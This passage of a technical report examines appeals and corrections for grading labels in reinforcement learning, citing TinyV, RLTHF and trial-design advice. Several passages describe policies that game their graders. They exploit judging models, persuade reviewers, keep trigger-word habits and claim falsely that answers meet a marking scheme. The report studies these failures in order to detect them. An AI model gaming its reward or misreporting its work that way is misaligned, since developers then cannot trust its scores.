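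Seattle's current law took effect on January 1, 2025 and covers other app-based workers, such as delivery drivers. In March 2026, a federal appeals court refused to block it (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*, 2026). Except in cases of egregious misconduct, companies must investigate before deactivating a worker and give 14 days' notice, according to the City of Seattle. Workers can also see the records behind the decision. Companies must regularly send the city figures on deactivations and reinstatements, which will make it possible to calculate overturn rates but not error rates.

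The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. It also gives workers the right to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026).

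European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, says Uber had deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without any human involvement. Sterling reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and plans to appeal.

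### Rules for reward labels

A developer who lets people or models contest reward labels should also audit a random sample of the grades that nobody appealed. Suppose a grader rejects 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrongly, and a perfect reviewer overturns 80 of 125 appeals, as in the driver example. Someone then regrades 400 of the 875 unappealed rejections and finds about nine mistakes, which suggests about 20 among all 875. Adding the 80 successful appeals gives an estimate of 100 wrong rejections, with a margin of error of about 9. Without the audit, the developer would know only that the number was between 80 and 955. Accepted answers need a separate random audit, because this one covers only rejections.

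The developer should compare groups of answers by the grader's errors, because a group with more mistakes can have fewer successful appeals. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 good answers in English and 1,000 in Swahili, and the grader wrongly rejects 100 of the English ones and 300 of the Swahili ones. Few of the people who can appeal read Swahili well:

| Language | Good answers rejected | Deserved appeals | Undeserved appeals | Appeals overturned | False rejection rate |
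|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 10% |
| Swahili | 300 | 60 | 60 | 50% | 30% |

A developer who used successful appeals to decide what to fix would start with the grader's mistakes in English, even though its error rate is three times as high in Swahili. The developer would discover this only by auditing a large enough sample of answers in each language.

The developer should also record the reason for each reversal. The reviewer may have found that the original grade was wrong, or the policy may have changed its answer, like a driver who is reinstated after renewing a licence. In the second case, the original rejection was correct and should stay in the data alongside the grade for the new answer. If the developer has lost the answer or the evidence needed to judge it, dropping the grade is safer than deciding for the appellant, as Appeals Centre Europe does, because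 training could then reinforce an answer that nobody has checked.

The overturn rate is still useful for spotting sudden changes. If the same people can appeal under the same rules and the rate jumps from one week to the next, the grader may have developed a fault. But if the developer makes appealing easier, the rate may fall simply because more people with weak cases appeal.

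## Applying corrected grades and testing whether training improves

A corrected grade can improve a model only if training uses it, and correcting grades is worthwhile only if it helps more than spending the same money on something else. Few experiments have trained a model on corrected grades and measured the effect. The closest thing to a test of appeals comes from mathematics, where a small model rechecks answers that a rule-based program has rejected.

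### Rechecking rejected mathematical answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) first audited Prime Verifier, a widely used program that compares answers with a key. A language model wrote four answers to each of about 250,000 problems, and the program rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other models then compared each of these with the key, and a rejection counted as mistaken only if both called the answer correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejections were mistaken, which is the 38.5% cited earlier.

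The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 answers by hand and agreed with the models on 199. The audit therefore rarely mistook a fair rejection for an unfair one, but it may have missed some unfair ones. In their abstract, the researchers describe the 38% as a share of all the model's answers, but the 87,000 are only about 9% of that total of roughly one million.

The most common cause was a difference in wording. For example, the answer key had "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Differences in formatting and notation came next, such as when the key gave a range as an interval and the model wrote k < −5.

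These mistakes also wasted training. Early in training on a set of hard questions, the program marked no answer correct for about half of the questions, while the two models did so for only 35%. Grading mistakes alone therefore kept the policy from learning anything from about 15% of the questions.

Using two large models to recheck every rejection would be too slow, so the researchers trained a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to do it. They collected 638,000 examples, some from the audit and some that a larger model wrote by rephrasing answers, and trained on 159,000 of them, half correct and half incorrect. The rechecker sees the question, the key and the policy's answer, and replies "True" or "False". It runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, and it makes each training step take 6% longer. A version that reasoned before replying did about as well, but training with it took 54 hours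 instead of 19.

They then trained two models on 5,000 questions, with and without the rechecker:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, program alone | Qwen2.5-7B, with rechecker | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, program alone | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with rechecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
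| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Gupta and Joshi's survey uses the first model's average scores, which rise from 51.8% to 54.5%. Most of that gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a test the researchers built from questions on which Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected an answer. Without that test, the first model's average rises only from 49.5% to 49.7%, and the second's from 55.3% to 56.9%. The first model's lower AMC score means little because the percentages imply a difference of one answer on an 83-question test.

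The other three tests may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier graded them and could have rejected correct answers too. But the researchers chose training questions that had already produced mistaken rejections, so the rechecker would probably help less on an ordinary mix of questions. They also tried to avoid mistaken rejections by training on questions with easily checked answers. This gave lower averages than using the program alone on the harder questions, 49.2% and 56.6%.

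Xu, Li and colleagues also offer a proof that false rejections make each training step less productive. The proof assumes that the gap in success rate between a policy trained on correct grades and one trained on faulty grades stays the same across steps, although both start from the same model and so the gap starts at zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence, but they cover only final answers in mathematics, not the reasoning behind them, and only one training algorithm.

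Nobody has reported how often the rechecker accepts bad answers, as Gupta and Joshi point out, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. The rechecker reviews every rejection and no acceptances, so it gives every bad answer that was rejected a second chance to pass. If it wrongly accepted 10% of the 139,000 rejections that the audit upheld, it would pass 13,900 bad answers, whereas Prime Verifier alone probably passes very few.

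A policy might also learn to fool the rechecker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy exploited a judging model trained specially for the task, and its reward stopped tracking its true accuracy near step 450. In another experiment, on programming, training stalled at a score of 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. The mathematical rechecker is smaller than either of these two judges, but its job is easier because it has the answer key.

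Other rechecking systems have produced similar or smaller gains. One that uses a model to recheck answers rejected by a rule-based program added 2.3 points. Another, xVerify, grades far more accurately than a standard rule-based program but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call their own method an "appeal mechanism", although nobody files an appeal. A small model rechecks some of the rejections, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi, to estimate the false rejection rate. The training algorithm then adjusts for that rate. Suppose the program rejects 20% of good answers and accepts 10% of bad ones, and the algorithm counts each acceptance as +0.2 and each rejection as −0.8. The average for each kind of answer is then

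good: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

bad: 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.70

On average, training then leaves good answers alone and makes bad ones less likely. The two weights depend only on the false rejection rate, so the developer doesn't need to know how often the program accepts bad answers. With planted formatting errors, the score was 31.2 with the method and 20.4 without it. With real graders, the method raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed when answer keys were wrong, since the chance of that mistake depends on the question and a single overall rate describes it badly.

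### What each kind of second review buys

The rechecker reviews every rejection, whereas an appeal procedure would review only those that someone contests. To compare the two, suppose a grader judges 1,000 answers, half of them good. It rejects 20% of the good answers and accepts 10% of the bad ones, so J, the share of the true signal that it passes on, is 0.70. Every reviewer has the same error rates and makes mistakes independently:

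| Procedure | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted | J | Gradings per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 100 | 50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Regrade everything and keep the new grade | 100 | 50 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Review all 550 rejections | 20 | 95 | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| Review 100 appeals, all deserved | 20 | 50 | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| Review 125 appeals, 80 deserved | 36 | 55 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Majority of three | 52 | 14 | 0.87 | 2.25 |

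As before, regrading everything gains nothing. Reviewing all the rejections recovers 80 good answers but also accepts 45 more bad ones. Reviewing only the 100 wrongly rejected answers recovers the same 80 without accepting any more bad ones. Taking the majority of three grades does slightly better still but requires about twice as many gradings, even if the third grader judges only the quarter of answers on which the first two disagree.

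Write w for the share of wrongly rejected answers that someone appeals, and u for the share of rightly rejected ones. Then

J = 0.70 + 0.16w − 0.09u

The 0.16 is the 20% of good answers that the grader rejects, times the 80% chance that the reviewer overturns each rejection. The 0.09 is the 90% of bad answers that the grader rejects, times the 10% chance that the reviewer wrongly passes each. With these error rates, encouraging appeals of wrongful rejections matters more than discouraging appeals of correct ones. But if training taught the policy to persuade the reviewer, so that 30% of undeserved appeals succeeded, the 0.09 would become 0.27. Reviewing every rejection would then lower J to 0.59, which is worse than no review.

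The row with 100 deserved appeals assumes an ideal case, in which appellants know when a grade is wrong and a deterrent keeps everyone else from appealing. Appeals would also rescue fewer answers if reviewers shared the grader's mistakes. And if the policy could exploit the 50 false acceptances that appeals leave in place, a developer might prefer the majority vote, which leaves 14, despite the extra grading.

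Better first grading is an alternative to any of these. Halving both of the grader's error rates would raise J to 0.85, almost as much as perfect appeals would. If 10% more spending on instructions, time or a better checker could do that, the developer wouldn't need appeals to get the same signal.

### When a correction has to arrive

In direct checking, a correction has to arrive before the training step that uses the grade. The mathematical rechecker is fast enough for this. If a person takes a day to decide an appeal, the developer has to hold the disputed answer out of training until the decision is made.

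A late correction is hard to apply because one wrong grade changes the advantage of every answer in its group. In the earlier example with eight answers, A and B were good, but the checker wrongly rejected B. Changing the stored grade doesn't alter the policy, so undoing the mistake would mean adding 2.11 to B's advantage and subtracting 0.92 from A's and 0.20 from each of the six bad answers'. By the time the correction arrives, later steps have changed the policy, and it has written new answers influenced by the mistake.

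Late corrections can still improve future grades. Xu, Li and colleagues went through the same 5,000 questions 12 times, so fixing an answer key after the first pass would have improved the grades in the other 11. If the checker had rejected every answer to a question, the developer can ask the model that question again.

Correct grades alone often don't remove a habit that the policy has already learned from false acceptances. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, most policies kept using their trigger words even when a perfect checker graded some of the training steps. Those steps rewarded correct arithmetic but didn't penalize the trigger words, which were harmless. The safer remedy is to return to a copy of the model saved before the habit appeared, repair the grader and train again.

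The developer should also remove the bad answers from any data it plans to reuse. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on another model's worked solutions. Only 1.2% of those solutions exploited the grader, but two of the six models began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

Repairing the grader usually helps more than reversing grades one at a time. In one experiment in the same survey, researchers retrained a judging model on the meaningless answers that had fooled it. Its false acceptances during training fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and none of the runs collapsed as earlier ones had. But when researchers searched again, they still found answers that fooled the repaired judge 9% to 31% of the time.

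Developers can simply correct a human comparison if they haven't yet used it to train a reward model. After that, they also have to retrain the reward model. If they have already trained a policy with that reward model, they have to retrain the policy too, because correcting the reward model doesn't change what the policy learned.

### Correcting preference labels

Nobody appears to have published a trial of appeals on human preference labels, in which developers trained one model on the labels that survived appeal and another on the original labels. In the closest experiment, researchers sent people the labels that looked most likely to be wrong to review, but nobody had contested them.

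*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used two public datasets, HH-RLHF and the TL;DR collection of summaries. GPT-4o first labelled every comparison, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. They then looked for comparisons in which the reward model scored GPT-4o's chosen answer low relative to the other. They automatically reversed the labels on the most extreme of these and replaced many of the others with human labels. They retrained the reward model and repeated the process several times, until human labels covered 6% to 7% of the data.

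The final reward model relabelled the whole dataset, and the researchers trained a policy directly on those comparisons. As a control, they added the same number of human labels to GPT-4o's at random. A newer judging model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each policy's answers with those of the model before this training:

| Labels | HH-RLHF, comparisons won | TL;DR, comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
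| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting clearly helped, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right labels to correct. The targeted group also benefited from repeated retraining and relabelling, which the random group didn't get. The researchers also left doubtful labels out of the reward model's training data and counted each human label several times.

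Those last two steps were essential. On a quarter of the HH-RLHF data, the full method raised the reward model's agreement with human choices from 75.0% to 87.7% in five rounds. With human labels but without those two steps, agreement reached only 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels, because the uncorrected labels outnumbered the corrected ones. A developer who fixes a few thousand appealed labels in a dataset of hundreds of thousands may likewise see no change in the reward model, even if every correction is right.

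Giving corrected labels more weight has risks. Counting each human label eight times worked less well than counting it four times, probably because the reward model overfit to those examples. Appealed labels would come mostly from people who know how to appeal, so extra weight would favor their concerns over everyone else's.

### Designing a fair trial

A trial of appeals should compare them with the best other use of the same money. Buying more labels of the same quality would be too weak a rival. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large dataset of comparisons, found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved its reward model, while adding carefully selected ones did. It put the cost of a human label at 10 to 70 cents. At 40 cents, 20,000 comparisons cost $8,000, and another 10% buys 2,000 reviews at the same price:

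| Group | What the extra $800 buys |
|---|---|
| Original labels | Nothing |
| Appeals | Review of up to 2,000 contested labels |
| Random review | Review of 2,000 labels drawn by chance |
| Better first grading | Clearer guidelines and more time for each comparison |

Comparing appeals with random review shows whether appellants find mistakes better than chance. Comparing appeals with better first grading shows whether a developer should have an appeal procedure at all. The budget has to include the time spent filing appeals and the work of building any rechecking model. The 6% figure in the mathematics experiment leaves out collecting 638,000 examples and training the rechecker. All four groups should weight corrected labels in the same way and retrain equally often, or the trial will have the same flaw as the one with targeted labels.

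The developer should train several models in each group, because two runs on identical data can end differently. If runs typically vary by 1 point (one standard deviation), the difference between two groups has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points with three runs each and 1.5 points with five. A gain of 2.6 points, as in the mathematics experiment, would be barely detectable with three runs per group. At least one model should come from outside the Qwen family, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. One of the two models in the mathematics experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the one that improved even on random rewards.

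Experts who took no part in the grading or the appeals should judge the finished models on new questions, without knowing which group each model came from. They need enough time to check the answers, because a policy trained to satisfy hurried raters may also satisfy hurried experts. Using the reviewer as the examiner would favour whichever policy had learned to produce answers it approves. The choice of examiner can greatly change the ranking. In Pall's test, the rankings from text matching and from the judging model alone had a slightly negative correlation (−0.27).

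The developer should also measure false rejections and false acceptances at the start and end of training, both in the first grader's labels and in the labels after review. It should measure them on the policy's own answers and on a fixed set of answers. If errors fall on the fixed set, the cause can't be the policy learning to avoid answers the grader rejects.

Appeals could also create errors that a policy can exploit, because it can learn to fool the reviewer as well as the first grader. Error rates measured at the start of training won't reveal these errors. The developer should compare the reward with expert judgements throughout each run, test the reviewer with empty and meaningless answers, and read a sample of successful appeals to see what they have in common. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the reward went wrong only near step 450, so a run of 200 steps could end before the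 problem appears.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) shows how such a check can work. Its researchers trained a policy with a judge that followed a marking scheme. The policy increasingly claimed that its answers met the scheme, even when they lacked a derivation the question asked for, and the judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and had a model regrade the answers that contained them. The model had to quote the text that earned each point, and the researchers removed the credit if the quotation was missing or only a heading. The search could find only phrases the researchers had thought of, so a trial of appeals should also have experts regrade a random sample of accepted answers.
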